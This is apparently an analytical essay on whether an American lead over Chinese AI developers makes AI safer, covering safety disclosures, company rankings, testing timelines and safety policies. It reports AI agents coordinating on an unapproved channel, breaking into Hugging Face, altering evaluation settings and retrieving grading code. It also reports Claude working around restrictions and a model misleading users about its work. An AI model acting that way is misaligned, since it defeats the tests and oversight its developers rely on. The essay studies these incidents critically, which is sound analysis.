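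All of these tests measured what a person can get from a model by prompting it, so they understate the danger of open-weight models, whose users can also remove the refusals. Keeping the weights private also helps a company detect misuse. Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* mentions a September 2026 report in which Anthropic described attempts by users in unnamed countries to get Claude's help with research that could contribute to biological weapons. Anthropic could notice these attempts because they went through its service, but Z.ai can't see what people do with copies of GLM-5.2 on their own computers.

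Keeping a model's weights private helps a company stop misuse, but it doesn't show that the company is conscientious. A careless closed developer could stop some misuse that a careful open one couldn't, and Alibaba has the same advantage when it keeps a model closed. The evidence on misuse therefore supports closed models more strongly than it supports American ones.

### What Chinese developers test and publish

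Anthropic also reports that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published results for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. A larger count by the research firm SemiAnalysis in October 2026 covered 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to a specific model in only 31 cases (3.6%), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Results were available by the launch date for nine models, and SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813.

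Counting models makes these companies look worse than counting companies does, because one company may release the same model in many sizes and versions. Some of the 857 models would also have been too weak to need tests for catastrophic risks. The figure covers only Chinese companies, so it doesn't compare them with American ones. Still, nine sets of results by launch day in nearly six years is very few.

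*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites reports that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for self-replication and cyberattack abilities without publishing the results. Private tests may help a company decide whether to release a model, but outsiders can't check that the tests took place or that the company acted on the results.

Chinese tests also tend to cover different dangers from foreign ones. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, foreign evaluations emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones concentrate more on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values. A Chinese company can therefore spend a lot on what its regulators call safety but still learn little about whether its model could help someone make a pathogen.

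Developers' safety promises have not reliably predicted what they do. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry association. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek was absent when companies signed an updated version the following July. It also found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the international commitments made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul had fulfilled them, though it called compliance in the rest of the world patchy.

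Chinese practice changed in 2026. In February CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, added frontier risks to its safety benchmark, as *AI Safety in China #26* reports. It later invited companies to register for that year's assessments, according to *ChinAI #351*. In September, the government's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 listed loss of control among the risks of AI. Officials have since announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models*, Beijing may also sort open-weight models into tiers, presumably with stricter rules for the riskier ones. Much of this is still guidance or planning, and it isn't yet clear what a company would have to do before releasing a dangerous model.

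The companies' own steps are more concrete:

- Tencent (2026) promised to publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks, alongside the weights of its Hy4 model in November. The 81-page card included outside evaluations of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company according to Thorbecke. Tencent also limited the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data to make misuse harder, as reported by Chang (2026), in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety*.
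- Moonshot reduced the cyberattack abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- Alibaba added safeguards to its latest flagship model and kept the more powerful version closed.
- DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, to assess one of its models. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) says that Concordia designed, ran and interpreted the tests, that DeepSeek didn't review or veto the findings, and that the fee didn't depend on them.

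DeepSeek's arrangement looks reasonably independent for a commissioned study. But Concordia published the assessment on November 26, and the number in the model's name suggests the model dates from August 13. If so, the findings came out more than three months later, too late to help anyone decide whether to use the model when it was new.

Thorbecke attributes the change both to debates abroad about existential risk and to growing pressure within China. This slightly weakens Amodei's view that he had no way of pressing DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety practices. The practices may have spread to China anyway, a year or two later. If they keep spreading, it will matter less for safety whether an American or a Chinese company is in front.

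### Ranking the companies

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine American, Chinese and European companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to June 3. The overall scores use the American grade-point scale, on which an A is worth 4.0. "Existential safety" covers a company's strategy, monitoring and research for keeping very advanced AI under control.

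| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI (US) | C (2.28) | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind (US/UK) | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D |
| Meta (US) | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | F |
| Z.ai (China) | D- (0.88) | F | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- (0.87) | F | C- | F |
| xAI (US) | F (0.65) | D- | F | F |
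| DeepSeek (China) | F (0.47) | F | D- | F |
| Mistral (France) | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

Anthropic and OpenAI come first and second in the safety index, as they did in Lambert's ranking of ability that July. Below them, the two rankings have little in common. Lambert put xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, fourth in ability, but it is seventh of nine for safety, below two Chinese companies. Google DeepMind is third for safety, but Lambert ranked it behind Z.ai. Moonshot, which came third in ability, isn't in the index.

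The grades are fairly good evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI are more careful than most of their rivals. They are much weaker evidence for the argument that the US should stay ahead of China, because a policy that holds back every Chinese developer helps xAI as much as it helps Anthropic. A country's rules don't predict the grades well either. The reviewers thought Z.ai's and Alibaba's ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation, but Mistral came last even though the European Union has some of the strictest AI laws.

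The institute has little reason to flatter Anthropic. Its head, Max Tegmark, is a critic of Amodei's strategy, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic risks. But its method favours companies that disclose more, so a secretive company with thorough tests would still get poor marks. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and one of those is whether the company answered the institute's own survey, which Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

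Tests of the models themselves give similar results for the leading developers. The risk index from Concordia, a Chinese organisation, compares what a model could do in dangerous fields with how well its safeguards hold. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk in every field over a year. Cyberattack, biological and chemical risk from DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models peaked early and then fell. The risk of losing control rose sharply for xAI's Grok. Concordia and an American campaign group, using different methods, both rated Anthropic and OpenAI favourably.

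The index also covers military use, where care is harder to define. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract because it wouldn't allow unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The reviewers still criticised the company's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that caused mass civilian deaths. Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used the system, and that the use didn't break the company's rules because a person had made the final decision. Closed developers are evidently limited in how well they can monitor military customers for misuse.

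No company got better than a D+ for existential safety. *AI Safety in China* (Wagner and Lindblad, 2026) lists a Concordia report from May that similarly found safeguards against misuse improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. Both a D+ and an F are far from adequate, which may matter more for this danger than the difference between them.

### Losing control

Two months after that report, OpenAI lost control of some of its agents in the cybersecurity test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. About 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that the agents communicated on a message board OpenAI hadn't approved, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Martin points out that the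 agents also concealed what they were doing.

According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, five agents built on other agents' work on July 19 to run commands on OpenAI's research computers. They changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code. An agent that can do this can interfere with the test its developer uses to decide whether the agent is safe.

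OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". California sued the company in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No court has ruled on that claim, but the facts point to ordinary carelessness as well as a new kind of failure. Hundreds of agents with strong hacking skills had a way to reach each other and the outside world, and OpenAI didn't stop them in time.

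Anthropic has had failures too, though with much smaller consequences. Its October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, describes Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

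In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. The police called the two months it took Anthropic to detect and report the incident "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times. Haiku is Anthropic's smallest line of models, and by then version 4.5 was well behind the frontier. Many companies, including Chinese ones, have agents that can fill in a web form. The failure came more from giving an agent access to real websites without watching it closely than from being ahead.

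### Why counting incidents doesn't settle it

On the public record, OpenAI and Anthropic have had worse accidents of this kind than DeepSeek or Moonshot. The number of incidents the public knows about depends on more than care, however. If a developer's agents carry out n tasks, each task has a probability p of causing an incident, and outsiders hear about a fraction d of the incidents, the expected number of known incidents is

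n × p × d.

A leading company can have more known incidents than a follower even if its agents are safer per task. Suppose its agents carry out ten times as many tasks as the follower's and cause incidents one-fifth as often per task. If outsiders hear about 80% of the leader's incidents and 10% of the follower's, the leader will have 16 times as many known incidents. These numbers are invented, but the leaders do run a great many agents, and Anthropic and OpenAI have given outsiders much more to examine than most of their rivals have.

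How many incidents become public also depends on their type. An attack on another company is hard to hide, because the victim can investigate it. If a Chinese company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the world would probably have learned about the break-in, though perhaps not who was responsible. The lack of a known case is therefore modest evidence that none has happened. Nobody would have connected a spam message on a police website with Claude if Anthropic hadn't gone looking. Minor failures like this could be common at companies that publish little.

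The probability p also combines two different things, the developer's care and the model's ability. A model too weak to find a way out of its test environment will stay there even if its developer takes no precautions. The leader therefore meets new failures first, and followers can learn from them if the leader describes what went wrong, as METR's investigation did for the break-in. Such lessons may be one of the better reasons to want the most transparent company in front. But the leader's first serious failure might be one that nobody recovers from, in which case a leader that was only moderately careful would have done more harm than a careless follower.

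A fairer comparison would give models of similar ability the same test of whether they try to escape or deceive their developers, but few such comparisons exist. Thorbecke reports that a Shanghai laboratory linked to Fudan University tested five of the best open-weight models and detected early signs of behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. This suggests that the developers behind will face the same problem once their models are stronger, but it doesn't show which developers will handle it better.

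### Is the most careful company careful enough?

METR examined Anthropic's precautions in a review published on October 20, 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour their developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to its training of the models to behave well.

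METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This is a serious problem for the lead argument, because Anthropic comes first in the safety index. If its models are safe mostly because they can't yet do enough harm, a larger lead would remove that protection from the company in front first. A follower with worse safeguards and a model six months older might present less risk of this kind, because its model can do less. Anthropic deserves credit for giving METR the evidence to reach this unflattering conclusion. Few of its rivals have allowed comparable scrutiny, so we can't conclude that their monitoring is any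 better.

Some safety staff at the leading companies have lost confidence in their employers. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and, according to Martin, warned that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. Coxon said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but considered current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By early October, David Robinson had left OpenAI, calling its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. By December, some employees at both companies reportedly feared that unreleased models were becoming too powerful to launch safely, Thorbecke wrote.

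These warnings are weak evidence about how American companies compare with Chinese ones. People who worry about AI probably prefer to work for companies that talk about its dangers, and a Chinese employee might find it riskier to resign with a public warning. The warnings are better evidence about whether the leading developers are careful enough, because the people who gave them had seen the work from inside. Robinson's criticism deserves particular weight because he had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, which outsiders use to judge the company.

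On October 8, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies, whereas Karnofsky argues for having careful people build AI at the frontier. If many do leave, the companies may lose the staff who made them more careful than their rivals. Those who stay may make the next model safer, but they also make it easier for the company to build. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, and if the people behind its 2026 safety record have left by then, that record will be a poor guide to how the company will act.

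## Does competition shorten safety testing?

Even a careful company may test less when a rival is close behind. Anthropic says this happens, and models of races explain why it might. The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI, where people involved in testing have twice told reporters that a launch date left too little time. In 2026, though, both OpenAI and Anthropic held back models they could have sold.

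### From six months to a few days

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. That July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before tests for catastrophic risks began, then squeezed the tests into about a week. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the tests took nine days and that Altman had wanted to launch ahead of Google. OpenAI told the Post that it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. It published the model's system card on August 8, almost three months after the launch.

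The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI's staff and outside groups now had days for testing that had once taken months, citing eight people familiar with the process. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient.

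The change fits the idea that competition shortens testing. In early 2023 no other company had released a model comparable to GPT-4, whereas o3 had several competitors. But OpenAI had also changed how it tested. Its *Preparedness Framework*, revised four days after the Financial Times report, requires automated tests for every model it covers. Slower "deep dives", such as attempts by experts to misuse the model or laboratory studies in biology, follow only if an internal safety group wants more evidence. According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), OpenAI relied more on automation to speed up product development. A company that releases small improvements every few weeks doesn't need six months to test each one, but o3 was more than a small improvement.

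Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. Competition may damage testing most by leading companies to improve their models faster than anyone can finish a careful study of one, because this can happen without any manager cutting a test short.

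More testing time doesn't help if managers overrule the testers. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers felt that an update to GPT-4o was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because automated tests and trials with users had gone well. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people too much, and described the mistake publicly. The commercial pressure in this case came from users' approval of the update, and a longer test would probably have led to the same warning and the same decision.

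### Late reports and outside testers

Outsiders learn what a company tested mainly from its system cards, and in 2025 several came late. OpenAI launched its research agent, deep research, on February 2 and published the system card 23 days later. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on March 25 and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 that April, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

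Google said it had already tested Gemini for safety, and that may well be true even though its report came late. But users had to take Google's word for three weeks, and outsiders had no chance to object before the release. METR, which tested o3 for OpenAI, wrote that it had done so in a relatively short time and that more effort from testers would probably improve the model's results. A short test is therefore likely to underestimate what a model can do, which is why OpenAI's own framework treats any single round of capability testing as a lower bound.

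The public evidence for 2026 is more about reporting rules than how many days testing takes. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months instead of tying its fullest assessment to each new model. When it releases a model much more capable than those in the last report, it must also publish a discussion of how the new model changes the risks. For certain powerful models that it uses only internally, it must do so within 30 days of deciding that the rule applies.

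Under the same policy, outside reviewers see nearly all of a risk report and have 30 days to comment publicly, but Anthropic doesn't have to wait for their comments before it releases a model. METR's October 2026 review, for example, covered the risk from Anthropic's models as of July. Reviewers get more time and better evidence than a rushed test before launch would give them. But newer models may have replaced the ones they criticise, so it is easier for them to influence the next release than to stop the current one.

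### Competitor clauses

All three leading American developers have rules that allow for less careful rivals. OpenAI put its competitor clause into the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company said that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It must first confirm that this has really happened. It can then lower its safeguards for that type of danger only if three conditions hold:

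- OpenAI judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this.

The reasoning is that a safeguard does less good once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. This is sound for one company considering one danger, but weaker when several companies apply it. Suppose a careless release makes a kind of attack possible, and four other companies then relax their safeguards, each adding 2% to the total risk. Each can reasonably say that its share is too small to matter, but together they add 8%. The third condition doesn't prevent this, because it only requires a company to be more protective than the least careful developer.

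An open-weight model could also keep the clause available indefinitely, because nobody can recall downloaded weights. A closed company might improve its safeguards or withdraw its model, and OpenAI would then have no reason to keep its own safeguards low. OpenAI promised to announce any use of the clause, so the lack of any public sign that it has done so is fairly good evidence that it hasn't.

Fortune (2025) reported that Max Tegmark and others criticized the clause. One can defend OpenAI for saying in advance what it would do, because a company without such a clause might quietly lower its standards anyway. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, but it didn't set out conditions like OpenAI's.

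### What Anthropic promised before 2026

The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes it as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. The policy defined capability levels at which stronger safeguards became compulsory. If Anthropic couldn't put them in place immediately, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. Failing that, it would withdraw the model from customers or, if it couldn't protect the weights from theft, delete them. It also promised to pause training of any model at least as capable as the one affected until it met the required security standard.

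This was a serious promise, but weaker than some later accounts suggest. Anthropic expected that the policy's strongest restrictions "should rarely be necessary", and it had left most of the safeguards for future, more dangerous models undefined. It could also rewrite the policy. In May 2025, the same month it first applied the security standard to a model, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said it did this because the dangers in question didn't depend much on the few employees able to steal a model.

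The policy already had a clause about competitors. The 2023 version allowed for loosening the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as reckless development by a rogue state, and in consultation with governments. By May 2025, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

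### What replaced the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates the safeguards that Anthropic plans to implement regardless of what its rivals do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. The company writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The policy also adds risk reports and a list of public safety goals. Anthropic grades itself on the goals but doesn't treat them as binding.

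In the policy, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. It gave up the promise because of what it expected rivals to do, rather than in response to a particular release.

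The announcement gives further reasons: tests couldn't clearly show when a model had crossed a threshold, politicians had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to meet the highest security standards alone. Anthropic cited RAND, an American research institute, which had reported that protection against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need the government's help. The company could have made its future standards loose enough to be sure of meeting them, but it thought that would defeat their purpose.

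Competition was nevertheless a large part of the explanation. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense given the competition, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026). Firstpost reports that, in a statement to Business Insider, the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

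Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined in Version 3.0 as those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The last row below follows from what the policy leaves out:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the significant lead is gone |
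| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can contain the risk | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| At least one close competitor lacks strong precautions, or the evidence is unclear | No promise to delay |

The first row has the clearest written version of the argument for keeping a lead. Anthropic promises to use the lead for safety, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The policy doesn't specify how many months count as significant, and Anthropic decides for itself whether its lead qualifies.

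OpenAI has to confirm that a rival has been careless before it can lower its safeguards, so uncertainty keeps them in place. Anthropic's promise to delay, by contrast, applies only if it has clear evidence about its rivals, so it has made no commitment to delay when it is unsure. Clear evidence that no rival is close will be hard to get, since companies use new models internally for months before outsiders hear of them. Anthropic admits in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

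In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments and would rely on arguments it found reasonable. Tegmark blamed the companies for the race they now cited as an excuse. He told Axios that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* (2026). His point applies less well to Anthropic than to OpenAI, since Anthropic had asked for compulsory testing, though only once there was evidence of critical risks.

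Anthropic can reply that a promise it wouldn't keep was worth little. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, its board and an outside trust must now explicitly approve the decision, and it must tell the public how its precautions compare with its rivals'. It has also restored a little of what it removed by saying, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, wording it traces to an April clarification. Anthropic can still choose to be careful, but if it doesn't, outsiders can no longer point to a rule it has broken.

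### Models that companies held back

Anthropic took this kind of care about six weeks after the revision, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. The new promises about a lead didn't require this, because they concern models that speed up research, whereas Anthropic was worried about the model's ability to attack software. It gave up sales to the public while defenders repaired software flaws.

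The case supports the idea that a developer gives up less by holding back a model when it has a lead. Anthropic could keep Mythos Preview from most customers without losing them to an equally good model, and Chinese developers were probably many months from matching it. But the restraint was limited, since Anthropic had been using the model internally since February and by June had released a later model, Fable 5, to the public. Nobody knows whether Anthropic would have held back Mythos Preview for as long if OpenAI had been about to release something similar.

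OpenAI slowed its AI training in August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company planned to release, and a longer pause for its largest planned training run. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored.

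On August 7, OpenAI determined that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but in August it had not yet done so. It had launched GPT-6 Astra by September 11. Five weeks is enough time to improve security considerably, but it is short for a model that may be in the company's most dangerous category.

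Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the company had planned to release it in October and that it was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, by then the head of safety systems, said it was more likely than earlier models to mislead users about what it had or hadn't done, and to push ahead without permission, sometimes turning to outside tools that might be unsafe. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

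This is good evidence that safety tests can stop a release despite strong competition. OpenAI had already spent the money to train the model and had a release date in mind. However, the faults would also have put off customers, who don't want an agent that lies about its work. A company has less commercial reason to cancel a popular model over a small chance of catastrophe. OpenAI could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the decision probably set it back only a month or two and left it at the frontier.

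On the day of the cancellation, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Some checks would then happen before the launch date is near, when stopping is easier. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said that the company's stricter requirements were slowing releases. OpenAI had an obvious reason to emphasise this after the break-in. The cancelled model makes the statement believable, but the pace was still quite fast, with two Astra releases in about three months.

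### Which rival causes the pressure?

A lead over China would give testers more time only if Chinese competition is what takes it away. The known cases mostly point elsewhere:

| Case | What happened | Rival or reason named |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | About a week to test for catastrophic risks | Google |
| Deep research, February 2025 | System card 23 days late | None stated; possibly DeepSeek |
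| o3, April 2025 | Less than a week for some testers | Meta, Google and xAI |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Release reportedly brought forward | Google |
| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | Promise to pause removed | Unnamed competitors; weak regulation |

GPT-4o is the clearest case because the dates and the reported motive agree. The Financial Times named the American companies in the third row as the competitors OpenAI was trying to keep up with. Before GPT-5.2, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI because of Google's Gemini 3, and The Verge reported that the company moved the release forward in response. There is no public evidence that it cut safety tests to do so.

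DeepSeek provides the best evidence of Chinese pressure, though it hurried one or two OpenAI products at most. A week after R1 came out in January 2025, Altman called it invigorating to have a new competitor and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released deep research within days, without its system card. But its other release that week, o3-mini, seems to have been on schedule, since Altman had announced three days before R1 appeared that o3-mini would come out in about two weeks.

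After Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, China seemed closer than ever to catching up, yet OpenAI paused some of its training in August and cancelled a model in September. If Chinese competition were the main obstacle to careful testing, American companies should have been least careful in those months. OpenAI slowed down despite having only a small lead over China. Chinese competition may still have an effect, which OpenAI's alarm over the Hugging Face break-in could have outweighed.

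OpenAI's executives also worried about American rivals when they considered a longer pause. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that at a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed coordinating such a pause with rival laboratories. It notes that agreement might be hard to reach. In late November, OpenAI argued that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). But in August, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also spoke of preparing for similar advances outside OpenAI and "in the broader world", which could include China.

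At Davos, Amodei named geopolitical adversaries as his reason for not slowing down. He may be right about the overall pace of development, where military power is at stake over years. But companies allow days or weeks to test a model, and in that time they are more likely to lose customers or publicity to an American rival with a model of the same generation than to a Chinese company. China also affects safety rules because the security standard that Anthropic thought it couldn't meet alone is meant to stop state hackers from stealing a model. The Chinese government would have more reason to try to steal one if it were further behind.

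Investors add to the pressure, but their influence is hard to measure. Dubach reports that Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion in February 2026, the month it revised its policy. In investor presentations, the company forecast revenue of $26 billion for 2026 and $70 billion for 2028. It had also committed to about $78 billion of computing power through 2028. Spread evenly over three years, that is more than $2 billion a month, which it would owe even during a pause. It could use some of the computers for safety research or to serve existing customers, but it would struggle to meet its revenue forecasts without new models.

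The timing doesn't show that investors asked for the policy change. Amodei has acknowledged that Anthropic struggles to balance its safety mission with commercial pressure, and investors probably care about American and Chinese competitors alike. But the need to grow would remain even if every Chinese company disappeared. Testing also uses computing power that a company could sell. In September OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, while its new monitoring needed more.

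These cases are a small and uneven sample. Most concern OpenAI, whose staff talk to American reporters, and they provide little evidence of what Google or Anthropic does in private. Chinese pressure may also be growing, since an American company could lose customers within weeks to a cheap model as strong as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Still, most of the pressure with a named source has come from other American companies.

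Anthropic's revised policy shows that a lead over China might change little by itself. Anthropic promises to delay only if no competitor of any nationality is close, or if every close competitor can contain the risk. If Anthropic were two years ahead of every Chinese company but only two weeks ahead of OpenAI, and OpenAI lacked strong precautions, the policy would not commit Anthropic to waiting.

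## Does pushing the frontier raise the level that open models reach?

American companies mostly race one another, but their progress may also help the developers behind them. If an open-weight developer can copy enough of a new closed model to match it six months later, then building the closed model also lets anyone download an equally good one sooner. In that case, a careful company that pushes the frontier raises the capability available to careless users, which it could limit by slowing down. But if open-weight developers would have reached the same level on their own, slowing down mostly gives away the lead.

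### Three ways to keep up

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) analyzes how companies with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power stay close to them. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) combined. A company in Zhipu's position can invent better methods than the leaders, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Only inventing better methods could take it past them. Any of the three narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader, because a tenfold gap stays tenfold if both get twice as much out of every chip.

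Epoch AI thinks the leading AI companies probably innovate faster than the followers, because they have more compute and pay researchers better. Testing ideas takes compute, and AI companies spend most of theirs on experiments. Some inventions also save more as models get larger, including the Transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models. Researchers early in their careers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for prices. OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. But companies with few chips have a strong reason to use them well, and they can gamble on untested designs because a failed training run costs them less. DeepSeek invented a way to compress the memory a model keeps of the text it is working on (multi-head latent attention)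 and a form of reinforcement learning that uses less compute (GRPO).

Copying methods is easier, and sometimes a follower only needs to know that something is possible. After DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, knowing little more than the outline of its design. The team's system scored 80.3% on a measure of how well predicted shapes match real ones, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that the team's system took about half as much compute to train. Reasoning models spread in a similar way. OpenAI released the first one, o1, in September 2024, and several companies followed within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. DeepSeek's R1, for example, probably took about a tenth as much as o1, though the figure for o1 is a guess.

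Even so, Epoch AI doubts that copied methods can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. A follower that understood a new model perfectly on the day it came out would still need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would advance in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently can't skip the research. The leaders also learn from the followers by reading their papers and hiring their staff.

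### What distillation can transfer

Distillation probably helps followers most. The clearest evidence comes from DeepSeek, which used the outputs of its R1 model to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
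| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

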